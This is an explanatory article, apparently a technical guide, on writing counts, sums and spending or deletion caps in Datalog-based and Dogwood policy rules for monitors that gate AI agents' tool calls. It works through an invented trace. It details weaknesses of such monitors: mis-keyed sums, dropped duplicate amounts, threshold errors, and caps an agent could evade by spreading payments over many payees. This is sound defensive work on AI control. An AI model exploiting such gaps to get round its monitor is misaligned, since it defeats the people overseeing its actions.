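# Counts, sums and limits in rule languages for AI agents' tool calls

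## How a tool-call trace becomes facts that rules can count

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, which are functions that a developer has made available to the model, for example to transfer money or delete a file. A tool call consists of the tool's name and its arguments, such as an amount and a destination account. The tool returns a result, which the model uses to choose its next call. Since a transfer or a deletion can be hard to undo, developers can put a monitor between the agent and its tools. This separate program allows or denies each call before it takes effect, according to rules that people wrote in advance.

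Many of a monitor's checks need no memory of earlier calls. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), five of the obligations under test reduce, on the recorded runs, to checks of the current call alone. But rate limits, spending caps and rules such as "at most ten deletions" all need a count or a sum over earlier calls. *Agents as Software* (2026) gives the example of a shopping agent that makes several purchases, where the monitor may need to track the total spent to keep the agent within the user's budget. Checking each purchase separately would not be enough, since purchases that are harmless individually can still add up to too much.

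Datalog, a language of if-then rules over facts, suits many other policies about an agent's history. It can also express counts and sums, but when rules depend on their own conclusions, it can do so only under certain conditions. Those conditions are easier to follow with a concrete record of calls.

### What the monitor records

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* defines a trace as the sequence of user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results. Its monitors read only this sequence and cannot see the model's internal reasoning. Numeric limits depend on the tool calls and their results, in order of time.

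Raw tool calls need to be put into a standard form before rules can count them. *VIGIL* (2026) points out that an agent can read the same file through the shell, through a file-reading tool, or inside a larger request that also does other things. The system in that paper therefore turns every call into an event of a fixed type and keeps the events in the order of execution. If a cap on deletions covers the delete tool but not the equivalent shell command, the count will be too low, and the rule's wording won't reveal the mistake.

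A single tool call usually leaves more than one event, and Dogwood has a clear scheme for these events. Dogwood is a policy language for agents that AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing company, released as open source in August 2026. Its rules permit or forbid a tool call and can refer to the agent's past actions and their outcomes. It extends Cedar, an older AWS language that evaluates one request at a time. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that Cedar therefore gives the same answer to the same request whatever happened before.

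In AWS's hosted version, which AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* documents, an action can produce these events:

- A **request** event marks the call itself and carries its input fields, such as the amount.
- A **response** event appears when the tool returns successfully. It carries the inputs and the outputs.
- An **error** event appears when the monitor denies the call or the tool fails, and carries the inputs only.

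Each event also includes the caller, the resource, a request ID and a session ID. A session is the group of calls that the monitor treats as one trace.

The table below follows an imaginary agent that handles payments and files. The run had no numeric cap, and the only rule that stopped a call checked whether the agent knew the payee. The last two columns show running totals of the dollars the agent tried to transfer and the dollars it did transfer.

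| Minute | Call | Tool | Argument | Outcome | Attempted so far | Completed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | t1 | transfer | $100 | success | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | t2 | transfer | $100 | success | $200 | $200 |
| 2 | d1 | delete | file x | success | $200 | $200 |
| 4 | t3 | transfer | $250 | denied: unknown payee | $450 | $200 |
| 58 | t4 | transfer | $300 | success | $750 | $500 |
| 59 | d2 | delete | file y | success | $750 | $500 |
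| 61 | t5 | transfer | $300 | success | $1,050 | $800 |
| 62 | t6 | transfer | $200 | success | $1,250 | $1,000 |
| 63 | d3 | delete | file x | success | $1,250 | $1,000 |

Nine calls produce eighteen events: nine requests, eight responses and one error. Attempted transfers total $1,250, and completed transfers total $1,000. The agent made three deletions but deleted only two different files, because something had re-created file x before minute 63.

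The $1,250 total assumes that the monitor records a request event for every attempt, including the one it denied. AWS says its service records a request event "for each authorized request". If this is taken literally, the denied $250 transfer has an error event but no request event, and a sum over request events would be $1,000. Anyone who moves a rule from one monitor to another has to check which attempts each monitor records as request events, because the same rule can produce different totals.

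### From events to facts and rules

A Datalog fact is a statement with a name and a fixed number of values. The denied transfer and the one that followed it become:

```
request("t3", "transfer", 4).
amount("t3", 250).
error("t3", 4).

request("t4", "transfer", 58).
amount("t4", 300).
response("t4", 58).
```

The number at the end of each request, response and error is the minute. The call's identifier ties the facts about a call together and keeps transfers of the same amount separate, such as the first two, t1 and t2. Datalog works on sets, and a set holds each fact only once. If the monitor stored both transfers as `transfer(100)`, they would merge into one fact and the record would be missing $100.

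Rules derive new facts from old ones. This rule collects the completed transfers:

```
completed(c, a) :- request(c, "transfer", _),
                   response(c, _), amount(c, a).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". The letters `c` and `a` are variables, each of which can take any value but must keep it throughout the rule. An underscore stands for a value that the rule doesn't use. Call `c` is therefore a completed transfer of amount `a` if `c` is a transfer request, `c` has a response, and `a` is the amount of `c`. The rule yields five facts from the trace, from `completed("t1", 100)` to `completed("t6", 200)`, and none for t3, which has no response.

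So far this is an ordinary database query. Datalog also allows recursion, which means that a rule can use its own conclusions. This is useful in policies for agents because a document can influence an action many steps later. An agent may read a document from an unknown vendor, summarize it and put the summary in an email. Hidden instructions in the document could have shaped that email, whether it came two steps later or ten. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor built around this problem. FORGE records which events depend on which others and runs Datalog policies over that record on an engine called Soufflé. The system was called PCAS in the first version of the paper.

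Stripped of detail, FORGE's rules for untrusted influence look like this:

```
tainted(e) :- untrusted(e).
tainted(e) :- depends(e, s), tainted(s).
```

An event is tainted if it is untrusted itself, or if it depends on a tainted event. The second rule has `tainted` on both sides, and that makes it recursive. Take four facts to start from:

```
untrusted("doc").
depends("summary", "doc").
depends("email", "summary").
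depends("receipt", "order").
```

Krötzsch's lecture notes, *Modern Datalog*, compute the result of such a program in rounds. *D* is the set of starting facts, and *T*(*X*) is the set of facts that the rules yield in one step from a set of facts *X*. The rounds start with *X*₀ = *D*, and each later round is *X*ᵢ₊₁ = *T*(*X*ᵢ) ∪ *D*. The taint program runs as follows.

| Round | New facts | Reason |
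|---|---|---|
| 0 | the four starting facts | given |
| 1 | `tainted("doc")` | first rule |
| 2 | `tainted("summary")` | second rule, from `doc` |
| 3 | `tainted("email")` | second rule, from `summary` |
| 4 | none | |

Round 4 adds nothing, so the computation has reached its fixpoint, a set of facts to which the rules add nothing new. The receipt and the order stay untainted. A larger set in which both were tainted would also satisfy the two rules, but nothing supports the extra facts, and Datalog takes the smallest set that contains the starting facts and satisfies the rules.

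The procedure always stops if every variable in a rule's conclusion also occurs in that rule's conditions. Such rules only rearrange values that are already present, so they can derive only finitely many facts. Krötzsch shows that, for a fixed program, the size of the result grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, and the result doesn't depend on the order in which an engine applies the rules. These guarantees matter in a monitor because every tool call has to pass through the check, so an engine that might run forever could be used to stall the agent. In the first version of their paper, Palumbo and colleagues give this as a reason for choosing a language whose programs always terminate.

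### Deciding before the call runs

The monitor has to decide whether to allow a call before the call runs. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual cycle as intercept, evaluate and commit. The monitor suspends the call, works out the state that would result from it, and checks that projected state against the policy. If that state violates the policy, the monitor discards it, blocks the call and returns the reason to the agent, so that the agent can try something else. Otherwise the tool runs and the projected state becomes the current one.

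FORGE follows the same outline using Datalog. When a call comes in, the monitor finds the message that produced it and waits until the engine has received everything the call depends on. It then gathers facts about the call, the caller's identity and earlier events, and evaluates the policy on them together. If the rules derive `Deny` for the call, the monitor blocks it, even if they also derive `Allow`. If they derive only `Allow`, the call proceeds, and if they derive neither, a default applies. Dogwood also lets a forbid rule override any permit, and it denies by default.

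A monitor that tests the projected state includes the proposed call in the total before checking it against a limit. Suppose that a cap of $900 on completed transfers had been in force at minute 62, when the agent had completed $800 in transfers and proposed to send another $200. A monitor that checked only past transfers would allow the call, and the total could rise to $1,000. If the monitor added the proposed $200 first, it would block the call. A rule that sums response events has to add the proposed amount explicitly, because a call that has not run has no response.

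AWS's *Temporal policies* notes that a Dogwood rule about requests automatically includes the current one. AWS's sample rate limit therefore forbids a transfer when the count is greater than three, which allows three transfers and blocks the fourth. An author who assumed the count covered only earlier calls would be off by one.

All of this depends on a complete record. Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that a call the policy denies never runs, provided that the monitor intercepts every relevant call and the facts it passes to the policy describe the run accurately. Under their dependency rules, an extra link may block a call unnecessarily, while a missing link hides a dependency from the policy. Similarly, a spurious event can make a run reach its cap too early, and a lost event can allow a call that should have been denied. InfoQ reports similar conditions for Dogwood, whose code repository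 lists trusted timestamps, authenticated events and durable trace storage as requirements.

### Negation, aggregates and why a count is different

In Datalog, a negated condition, "not *p*", holds when the rules and facts give no way to derive *p*. This treats the record as complete, so anything absent from it is false. For instance, one of FORGE's airline rules denies a booking with baggage if there is no fact that the user asked for bags. In the running trace, a rule could use negation to define a pending call as one with a request event but no response or error.

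An aggregate is an operation, such as count, sum, min or max, that turns a set of facts into one value. Count gives 5 and sum gives $1,000 when applied to the `completed` facts of the whole trace. Dogwood also offers counts and sums, although its conditions are temporal logic formulas, not Datalog rules.

A rule or test is monotone if adding facts never invalidates its conclusions. The rules for `completed` and `tainted` are monotone. Once an email depends on a tainted summary, no later event can remove that dependence, so an engine that has derived `tainted("email")` can keep it permanently. Many conditions on an agent's history are also monotone. For example, a sample policy from AWS permits a transfer only to an account that an earlier balance lookup returned. Without the policy's one-hour time limit, a single matching lookup would satisfy this condition permanently.

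The condition "the number of completed transfers is 2" is true after minute 1 of the trace, because t1 and t2 have succeeded. It becomes false at minute 58, when the response to t4 arrives and the number rises to 3. The response only added a fact, yet it made a true condition false, so the condition is not monotone. The condition "at least 2" would have stayed true. Negation is not monotone either, since a pending call stops being pending when its response arrives.

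A count can safely change between tool calls, such as between minute 1 and minute 62, because the monitor evaluates the policy again for each proposed call. A change during a single evaluation can cause errors, because the engine adds facts in rounds. If it uses a count in round 2 and the rules add another fact to the counted set in round 3, any conclusion it drew from the old count may be wrong, and the procedure above has no step for retracting it. The engine can safely count `completed` facts because their rule uses only recorded events, so it can finish applying that rule before it counts. It can also safely count `tainted` facts if it first runs the recursion to its fixpoint, an ordering called stratification.

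If the rules that derive certain facts depend on a count of those same facts, there is no safe point at which to take the count. Krötzsch notes that most current Datalog systems do not support this kind of recursive aggregation, because it can lead to computations that never end or programs with no defined result.

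## Turning a written limit into a quantity to count

Suppose two written limits had applied to the run in the trace, "no more than two deletions" and "no more than $600 in transfers". Each limit's wording fits several different totals. The table shows the nine calls replayed under five readings. Each replay assumes that the agent proposes the same calls whatever the monitor denies, that the payee check still stops t3, and that every total includes the proposed call.

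| Limit | What the monitor counts | Calls the limit denies | What goes through |
|---|---|---|---|
| two deletions | delete requests | d3 | 2 deletions |
| two deletions | distinct files | none | 3 deletions of 2 files |
| two deletions, and reaching two breaks the rule | delete requests | d2, d3 | 1 deletion |
| $600 | all attempted transfers | t4, t5, t6 | $200 |
| $600 | completed transfers plus the proposed one | t5, t6 | $500 |

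### Calls or effects

Calls are the easiest thing to count, because the monitor sees each one, but they are a poor measure of harm when a single call can have many effects. If the delete tool accepts a list of paths, one call may remove 500 files, and a limit of two calls would allow 1,000. A limit on effects counts the files instead, but the monitor then needs the number of files before the call runs. It can count them if the arguments list every path. If the argument is a pattern such as `logs/*`, the monitor has to expand the pattern itself or get the number from the result, after the files are deleted. Counting calls is still reasonable for a tool that handles one file at a time, or for a rate limit that protects a server from load.

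Makers of cryptocurrency wallets face the same choice with payments. Portal, a wallet provider, lets customers cap the total that one transaction sends across a list of recipients. A recipient is the address that ends up with the funds, not the contract that the transaction calls. Parity, a blockchain developer, proposes a cap on net flow (outflow minus inflow) for a bridge between two networks, so that traders who move money in both directions don't use up the budget. In the trace, a $300 refund would lower a net total from $1,000 to $700. A net total suits a limit on exposure, but a gross total is safer against theft, because under a net cap every incoming payment makes room for another outgoing one.

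A rule can also sum the wrong tool's calls. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) gives the example of a private-banking agent whose trades may not exceed $60,000 per session. The published rule adds up a cost field on requests to `get_market_price`, the price lookup, rather than on requests to `execute_trade`. An agent that looked up one price and then made ten trades would add to the total only once.

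### Attempts or completed actions

AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* recommends counting attempts for most rate limits and cumulative caps, and using outcomes for rules that require an earlier step. It calls attempts the safer reading for a cap. A total of attempts includes calls that are still running, which a total of completed calls misses. Some rate limits are meant to restrict failed calls, such as a limit that stops an agent from repeatedly guessing account numbers.

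Counting attempted transfers can block legitimate ones. In the trace, the denied $250 transfer moved no money, yet it brings the attempted total to $450, so the $300 transfer at minute 58 goes over the $600 cap. If the agent then proposes only $100, the monitor has to refuse that too, because the attempted total is already $750, although only $200 has left the account. In its wallet service, the company Ripple uses a mixed total, which adds the new transaction to the amount that has already left the wallet. With that total, the $300 transfer goes through, and so would the $100 one. For a spending cap on an agent that makes one call at a time, the mixed total is the better choice, because it leaves out denied transfers and still blocks a call before it overspends.

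It is hard to tell from AWS's texts whether a Dogwood rule that sums request events behaves in the strict way or the mixed way. Read literally, the documentation's phrase "for each authorized request" leaves denied calls out of the sum. The authoring post defines an attempt as any call the agent issued, including denied and failed ones, and sums request events for that reason. The total at minute 58 is $500 on the first reading, so the transfer passes, and $750 on the second, so the monitor denies the transfer. Calls that the monitor allowed but the tool failed to carry out count on both readings, so the two differ only on denied calls.

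The banking walkthrough gives a third account, in which the gateway adds an action to the history "on successful execution". That conflicts with the error events in the documentation and is probably a loose description of response events. The other two accounts agree if "authorized" means "submitted for authorization". The documentation gives some support to this reading, since it includes the current request in a count before the monitor has decided on it. But the service could add the request event provisionally and drop it after a denial. AWS's worked examples don't settle the question. In one of them, a denied balance lookup blocks a later transfer, but the rule checks for an error event, so the example doesn't show whether the denied lookup also produced a request event.

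An author can use two calls to test whether denied attempts count toward a cap. For example, under a $600 cap on request events, the author proposes a $500 transfer that another rule denies, then a $200 transfer that breaks no other rule. If the monitor denies the second transfer, the denied $500 counted toward the cap.

### Events or distinct objects

The trace contains three deletions but only two deleted files. If the limit exists to bound how many files an agent can touch, the rule should count distinct files. A harmless retry does not increase that count, as when an agent repeats a deletion because the first response was slow to arrive. But file x existed again by minute 63, perhaps with new contents, and the second deletion destroyed those too. A limit on destructive acts should therefore count events. Dogwood has an operator for each quantity, which InfoQ lists as `count_within` and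 `count_distinct_within`. A distinct count requires consistent names, because `x` and `./x` are different values even if they refer to the same file.

The difference between counting events and counting distinct people matters most for approvals. One of AWS's sample policies allows an action once at least two matching events have occurred. A team could easily adapt it to require two approvals, but AWS warns against this because one supervisor who approves twice would satisfy the rule.

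Counting distinct callers wouldn't necessarily help. According to the banking walkthrough, the service combines the session ID with the user's identity, so two users who present the same ID have separate histories, and each history would contain only one caller. The rule needs a field that names the approver. That field has to come from the approval tool's result, because an agent that could fill it in as an argument could invent the second approver.

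### Whose total

A limit of "three transfers per hour" could mean three by this caller or three from this account. The field that separates the totals is called the grouping key, and the authoring post advises writers to name it wherever a rule counts or sums. Its example allows three refund attempts per hour "against the same account", so the rule counts only past refunds whose account matches the one in the proposed call. An agent could therefore attempt 150 refunds across fifty accounts in an hour without breaking the rule.

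A key that divides the total more finely always loosens the limit. A limit of two deletions per file would allow all three deletions in the trace, and a limit of $600 per payee allows $6,000 across ten payees. A per-account limit is still useful because it protects each customer from repeated charges, and a single overall total would let one busy customer use up everyone else's allowance. It is often sensible to use both, with the overall limit keyed to something the agent can't choose. The agent writes the payee argument, so an agent under an attacker's influence can spread its payments over many payees.

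SSP Wallet, a wallet for groups of signers, tracks spending per vault, per signer and per token. Tracking per signer also required deciding which transactions count toward a signer's cap. The cap applies to transactions the signer proposes, not to those the signer co-signs, so a junior signer with a $5,000 daily cap can co-sign a $50,000 transaction an executive proposed.

### Whether reaching the limit breaks it

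"No more than two" allows two and "fewer than two" allows one. AWS's examples of cumulative caps differ on this point:

| Limit in words | Test in the rule | A total exactly at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| forbid once the sum reaches 3,000 | forbid if total ≥ 3,000 | denied |
| block if the total would exceed $50,000 | forbid if total > 50,000 | allowed |
| no session can exceed $60,000 | permit if total < 60,000 | not permitted |

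With the 3,000 threshold, an agent that sends 1,000 at a time gets two transfers through, and the monitor denies the third. The $50,000 rule lets the agent use the full amount. Both rules match their wording. The $60,000 rule does not, because its test rejects a total of exactly $60,000, which doesn't exceed the limit. The walkthrough's expected results cover totals of $15,000, $37,000 and $67,000, so none of them would expose the mismatch.

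The right comparison also depends on whether the total includes the proposed call. To allow two deletions, the rule should deny when the total is more than 2 if the proposed call is included, and when it is 2 or more if not. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company's gateway for traffic to language models, where the typical pattern is to warn at 90% of an allowance and block at 100%. Blocking at 100% makes sense for a total of past use, because any further paid request would go over. For a cap on transfers, changing the comparison is not enough, because the next transfer can be any size.

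A rule format can make the writer choose whether a limit includes the threshold itself. In *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), a language model compiles an in-car assistant's policy into rules that each have a field, an explicit comparator such as > or ≥, and a threshold. "Open more than 20%" becomes a test for values greater than 20. With windows at 25, 100, 0 and 10 percent, the rule requires the assistant to close the first two. A reviewer can see from the comparator that a window at exactly 20% would stay open.

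### From prose to a Dogwood rule

The authoring post describes an AWS service that uses a language model to translate written policies into Dogwood in four steps. The service first splits the document into self-contained rules, each about particular tools. It then sets aside the rules Dogwood cannot enforce. The model translates the rest, using a schema of the agent's tools and their fields. Finally, Dogwood's command-line tools check that each policy parses and that every name in it exists in the schema. If a policy fails, the model receives the errors and tries again, for a limited number of rounds. The user gets the valid policies, each beside the sentence it came from, and a list of the rules set aside.

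The service sets aside four kinds of rule:

- General standards of conduct, such as acting in the customer's best interest, because they name no action to check.
- Instructions to change something, such as redacting a number, because the monitor can only allow or deny.
- Conditions that the language lacks, such as a ban on transfers at weekends and on bank holidays.
- Limits that pool several sessions, such as ten transfers a day across all of a customer's concurrent sessions.

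Only the last kind is about totals, but it covers many ordinary spending caps. The post also notes that a limit that resets at a calendar boundary needs a different control. Sorting comes before translation because a rule that Dogwood can't express might otherwise become a policy that passes every check but enforces something else.

The authoring service turns limits into forbid rules. Dogwood allows a call if any permit applies and no forbid does, so a limit written as a permit can't block a call that another permit allows. The banking walkthrough writes its $60,000 cap as a permit, next to another permit that allows any trade if the agent has fetched a price in the last 30 seconds. With both in force, a trade over the cap would still go ahead if the agent had just fetched a price. The 30-second window also differs from the written requirement, which was one minute.

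### How accurately language models translate limits

Measurements from 2026 cover whole policies, without separate results for counts and sums. They can show which mistakes to expect, but not how often a model picks the wrong total.

Getting a rule to compile is now fairly easy. In *ActPlane* (2026), an agent running GPT-5.5 turned 607 written policies into rules for an operating-system monitor. All of them compiled, and only two needed a second attempt. But a rule that caps the wrong quantity, such as the sum of price lookups, could also compile. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a model translating prose into Datalog may omit a clause, add an unsupported rule or misstate a condition. It proposes checking that each written requirement is represented by at least one formal rule, which would reveal a missing cap but not a cap on the wrong quantity.

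Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, studied errors in rules that a model extracted from two customer-service policies. Structural defects appeared in 36.7% of 79 candidate rules for an airline and 13.2% of 53 for a retailer. Some rules referred to an argument that the tool doesn't have, and one required authentication before the agent could use the authentication tools. Checks against the tools' schemas caught these defects but could not catch a reversed rule from a telecom policy. The policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the rule prohibited the request whenever a bill was overdue. It refused 47 of 49 payment requests when replayed over recorded runs that had ended successfully. A cap on the wrong total may be harder to spot, since it can give the same result as the intended cap on every call until a run comes near the limit.

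Accuracy figures depend heavily on the measure. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) compared extracted access rules with an annotator's version and found exact matches for only 30–64% of sentences, but 95.7% of 714 rules expressed what the sentence meant. The second test is fairer for access rules, which can take several equivalent forms. A high score on that test is less reassuring for a limit like "no more than $600 in transfers", because it can reasonably be translated as a total of attempted transfers or of completed ones, and the two give different decisions.

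Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, measured how often generated Cedar policies blocked recorded runs of a medical-records agent. On ordinary tasks with the benchmark's original tools, the policies blocked all 89 runs that attempted to write data. This shows wide coverage, but a block rate doesn't distinguish correct rules from overly strict ones. The paper leaves rules about an agent's history to future work because Cedar evaluates one request at a time.

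Translating a sentence into rules several times can reveal that it is ambiguous. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) notes that a model may produce different rules from the same sentence on different runs. Yu and colleagues run the extraction five times and keep the rules chosen by majority vote. For a numeric limit, if some runs count request events and others count response events, that would be a reason to rewrite the sentence rather than take a vote.

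AWS also leaves the final check to people. Its *StartPolicyGeneration* reference page advises users to review generated policies and test them in log-only mode, in which the monitor records its decisions without enforcing them. AWS Greenlight, a service released in preview in December 2026, drafts policies with a language model and uses automated reasoning to flag conflicts between them. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that before teams accept a proposed change, they can see which recorded calls it would block. For the $600 limit, such a preview would show whether the first transfer to fail is the one at minute 58 or minute 61, and someone who has never read a Dogwood rule could judge which is right.

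## Writing counts and sums in Soufflé and similar engines

Once an author has decided what a limit counts, the rule takes a few lines of Datalog. The examples below use Soufflé, the engine behind FORGE. Several other engines use similar notation, but some compute a different total from the same facts, so a spending cap that works in one can fail in another.

### The deletion limit and the spending cap

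Suppose that for each proposed call the monitor adds the usual `request` fact, plus a `proposed` fact that marks the call as the one to decide. The limit of two deletions is then:

```
.decl request(c: symbol, tool: symbol, minute: number)
.decl proposed(c: symbol)
.decl deny(c: symbol)

deny(c) :- proposed(c), request(c, "delete", _),
           n = count : { request(_, "delete", _) },
           n > 2.
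```

The `.decl` lines give the columns of each kind of fact, where `symbol` means text and `number` means an integer. Soufflé counts the matches for the body of the aggregate, which is inside the braces, and gives the result to `n`. At minute 63 the trace contains three delete requests, including the one for d3, so the rule derives `deny("d3")`. The condition `request(c, "delete", _)` outside the braces limits the denial to deletions. Without it, the rule would also block every transfer from then on.

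A $900 cap on completed transfers plus the proposed one needs a sum:

```
.decl response(c: symbol, minute: number)
.decl amount(c: symbol, a: number)
.decl completed(c: symbol, a: number)
.decl counted(c: symbol, a: number)

completed(c, a) :- request(c, "transfer", _),
                   response(c, _), amount(c, a).

counted(c, a) :- completed(c, a).
counted(c, a) :- proposed(c), request(c, "transfer", _),
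                 amount(c, a).

deny(c) :- proposed(c), request(c, "transfer", _),
           total = sum x : { counted(_, x) },
           total > 900.
```

The variable after `sum` is the value to add up. The two rules for `counted` put the proposed transfer in the same relation as the completed ones, so the total includes it. At minute 61 the total is $800 and t5 goes through. At minute 62 it is $1,000 and the rule denies t6. `min` and `max` have the same form as `sum`, and all three accept an expression such as `x + 1` in place of the variable.

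### How an outer variable creates groups

Soufflé has no separate "group by" clause. If a variable inside the braces already has a value from outside them, the engine computes a separate result for each value. Suppose the monitor records the file for each deletion as `path("d1", "x")`, `path("d2", "y")` and `path("d3", "x")`. This rule counts deletions per file:

```
deletions(f, n) :- path(_, f), n = count : { path(_, f) }.
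```

The first `path(_, f)` gives `f` its values, so each count covers only the deletions of one file. The count is 2 for file x and 1 for file y.

Groups are easy to create by accident. In the spending cap, `c` already stands for the proposed call. If the author writes `counted(c, x)` in the braces instead of `counted(_, x)`, the sum covers only that call's amount. The program still compiles, but it caps each transfer at $900 and doesn't limit their total. Using different variable names inside and outside the braces prevents this, and an author who wants a group can reuse the name.

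### What an aggregate returns when nothing matches

The first transfer in a run has no completed transfers before it, so any rule about earlier transfers starts with an empty set. A count of an empty set is 0. For `min`, Soufflé's *Aggregates*, a page of the engine's documentation, explains that the result has no value and that the rule containing it derives nothing. `max` has the same difficulty, since an empty set has no largest member. Consider a rule that denies a transfer more than twice as large as the largest completed one:

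```
deny(c) :- proposed(c), amount(c, a),
           m = max x : { completed(_, x) },
           a > 2 * m.
```

In the trace, this rule would block t4, because $300 is more than twice $100. It can never block the first transfer, even one of $50,000, because `m` has no value yet. The first transfer needs a separate limit.

The documentation does not specify the result of `sum` on an empty set. Zero is the usual convention in mathematics, but the spending cap above does not depend on it, because `counted` always contains at least the proposed transfer. A rule that summed only `completed` and then added the proposed amount would be riskier, because a first transfer of any size would pass if the empty sum had no value.

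Engines also differ on groups with no members. Krötzsch explains that a count in Soufflé can return 0 when a condition outside the braces supplies the group, but a count in Nemo, the engine used in Krötzsch's course, never does. Nemo forms groups only from the matches it finds, so an empty group doesn't appear.

Missing zeros matter in an "at least" requirement but not in an "at most" limit, since an empty group can't be over the limit. Suppose a Nemo program counts the approvals for each payment and denies the payment if the count is below 2. The rule blocks a payment with one approval, but a payment with none has no count, so the rule doesn't apply and the payment goes through if another rule allows it. An extra rule can fix this in Nemo by using negation to assign 0 to payments without approvals. Scallop, a Datalog-based language for combining rules with neural networks, instead has a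 `where` clause for listing the groups that must appear.

### The witness problem and nested aggregates

Suppose the author also wants to know which completed transfer was the largest. This rule looks reasonable, but Soufflé rejects it:

```
largest(c, m) :- m = max x : { completed(c, x) }.
```

The variable `c` has a value only inside the braces, where it runs through all five completed transfers, so there is no single value of `c` to put in the conclusion once the engine has computed the maximum. Soufflé's documentation calls this the witness problem, where a witness is the item that accounts for the result. For `max`, one could define the witness as the transfer with the largest amount, but a sum has no such transfer because every amount contributes to it.

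The usual solution is to compute the maximum first and then look for transfers of that size:

```
largest(c, m) :- completed(c, m),
                 m = max x : { completed(_, x) }.
```

On the trace this returns both t4 and t5, which are $300 each. Adding `completed(c, _)` outside the braces while leaving `c` inside them is a faulty repair that still compiles. It makes `c` a grouping variable, so each transfer is the largest in a group of one and the rule returns all five. In Scallop, `max[c](x: completed(c, x))` returns the witness, here the call, along with the amount.

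Soufflé doesn't allow one aggregate inside another either. The documentation states this as a current restriction of the language and gives no reason for it. Authors lose little, because they can store the inner result in a relation of its own. For the highest number of deletions of any one file, the `deletions` rule above supplies the counts, and a second rule takes their maximum:

```
busiest(m) :- m = max n : { deletions(_, n) }.
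```

The result is 2. The intermediate relation should keep the grouping key, here the file, even if the outer aggregate doesn't use it. Without the key, the relation would store equal counts from two files only once, and a sum over the counts would be too low.

### Sums that drop repeated amounts

The same loss can happen inside an aggregate, even if the facts are complete. The completed transfers in the trace are $100, $100, $300, $300 and $200, which add up to $1,000. An engine that removes repeated values before adding gets $100 + $300 + $200 = $600. With a $900 cap, it would let t6 through at minute 62 and miss the breach. An agent that only sent $100 at a time could keep sending money indefinitely, because its total would stay at $100.

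Scallop's manual has an example of this error. Three people have sales of 1,000, 1,200 and 1,000, and a sum over the sales figures alone returns 2,200 instead of 3,200. The rule has to name the person as a key to return the correct total. Nemo also removes duplicates, after reducing each match to the variables listed in the aggregate. In Krötzsch's example, a company emits the same amount of greenhouse gas in two years, and the sum counts that amount once unless the aggregate also lists the year.

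The following rules all return $1,000 for the completed transfers.

In Soufflé:

```
total(s) :- s = sum x : { completed(_, x) }.
```

In Nemo:

```
total(#sum(?x, ?c)) :- completed(?c, ?x) .
```

In Scallop:

```
rel total(s) = s := sum[c](x: completed(c, x))
```

Nemo adds only the first variable in the list, `?x`, and uses `?c` to keep the transfers distinct. Scallop uses `[c]` for the same purpose. Without `?c` or `[c]`, the result drops to $600.

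Soufflé needs no key because it adds one amount for every match. Its page on aggregates doesn't state this outright, but there is good evidence for it. According to *High Level AST Transformations* (Dowavic, 2019), a page from the Soufflé developers' wiki, when the braces contain more than one condition, the compiler saves the matches in a helper relation with a column for every variable in the braces, so two equal amounts with different call IDs remain separate. Krötzsch likewise observes that removing duplicates in Soufflé seems to require extra rules. The documentation also allows a constant in place of the summed variable. `sum 1` then counts the matches, whereas it could never exceed 1 if the engine removed repeated values first.

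Four other engines complete the comparison:

- clingo, an engine for answer set programming (a relative of Datalog in which a program can have several solutions), removes duplicates before it aggregates, according to Krötzsch. As in Nemo, the author can list the call ID next to the amount to keep equal transfers apart.
- RDFox, a commercial engine for graph data, lets the author control whether duplicates are removed.
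- FlowLog's *Language Overview* does not state a rule. Its sample program sums a variable that always equals 1 over the two-step routes between points in a graph. The sample would be pointless if FlowLog removed repeated values, so it probably adds one value per match.
- Rego, the language of the policy engine Open Policy Agent, leaves the choice to the type of collection. `sum([100, 100])` adds an array and returns 200, while `sum({100, 100})` adds a set and returns 100.

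| Engine | Sum of the amounts alone | How to get the other total |
|---|---|---|
| Soufflé | $1,000 | first derive a relation that holds only the amounts |
| Nemo | $600 | list the call ID after the amount |
| clingo | $600 | list the call ID after the amount |
| Scallop | $600 | name the call ID as a key |
| RDFox | set by the author | change the duplicate setting |
| FlowLog | probably $1,000 | first derive a relation that holds only the amounts |
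| Rego | $1,000 for an array, $600 for a set | use the other type of collection |

Adding one amount per match can instead make the total too high. Suppose each transfer has two labels, such as "rent" and "monthly", and a Soufflé author writes `sum x : { completed(c, x), label(c, l) }`. Every transfer matches twice, once per label, and the total is $2,000. A cap based on that sum would block legitimate transfers. Nemo's `#sum(?x, ?c)` avoids the problem because the label isn't among the listed variables. In any of these engines, it is safest to build a relation with exactly one fact per call, such as `counted`, and sum over that relation alone, using the call ID as the key where the engine needs one.

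Duplicates also affect counts. For the three deletions, Nemo's `#count(?c)` over call IDs gives 3, and `#count(?f)` over files gives 2. In Soufflé, `count : { path(_, _) }` gives 3, and to count distinct files, a rule author must first derive a relation of files. Duplicates don't change `min` or `max`.

### How Dogwood keeps equal amounts apart

Dogwood has the duplicate problem too, because it is based on metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL), a logic for statements about data in past or future events within time bounds. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes an earlier monitor for this logic and explains that its formulas work on sets. The paper's example limits each user's withdrawals to $10,000 in 30 days. In the sample log, Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30. If the formula collected only users and amounts, the two withdrawals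 would merge and her total would be $6,000. The formula therefore includes the condition `tp(i)`, which sets `i` to the event's time point, its position in the log. The withdrawals then differ in `i`, and MonPoly reports a total of $12,000.

The rules in AWS's documentation use the same device. Without the tool's full name and the field for the resource, a $900 cap in that style looks like this:

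```
exists (total: Long).
  (sum x for (x: Long), (t: Timepoint).
     where (formerly within 24h
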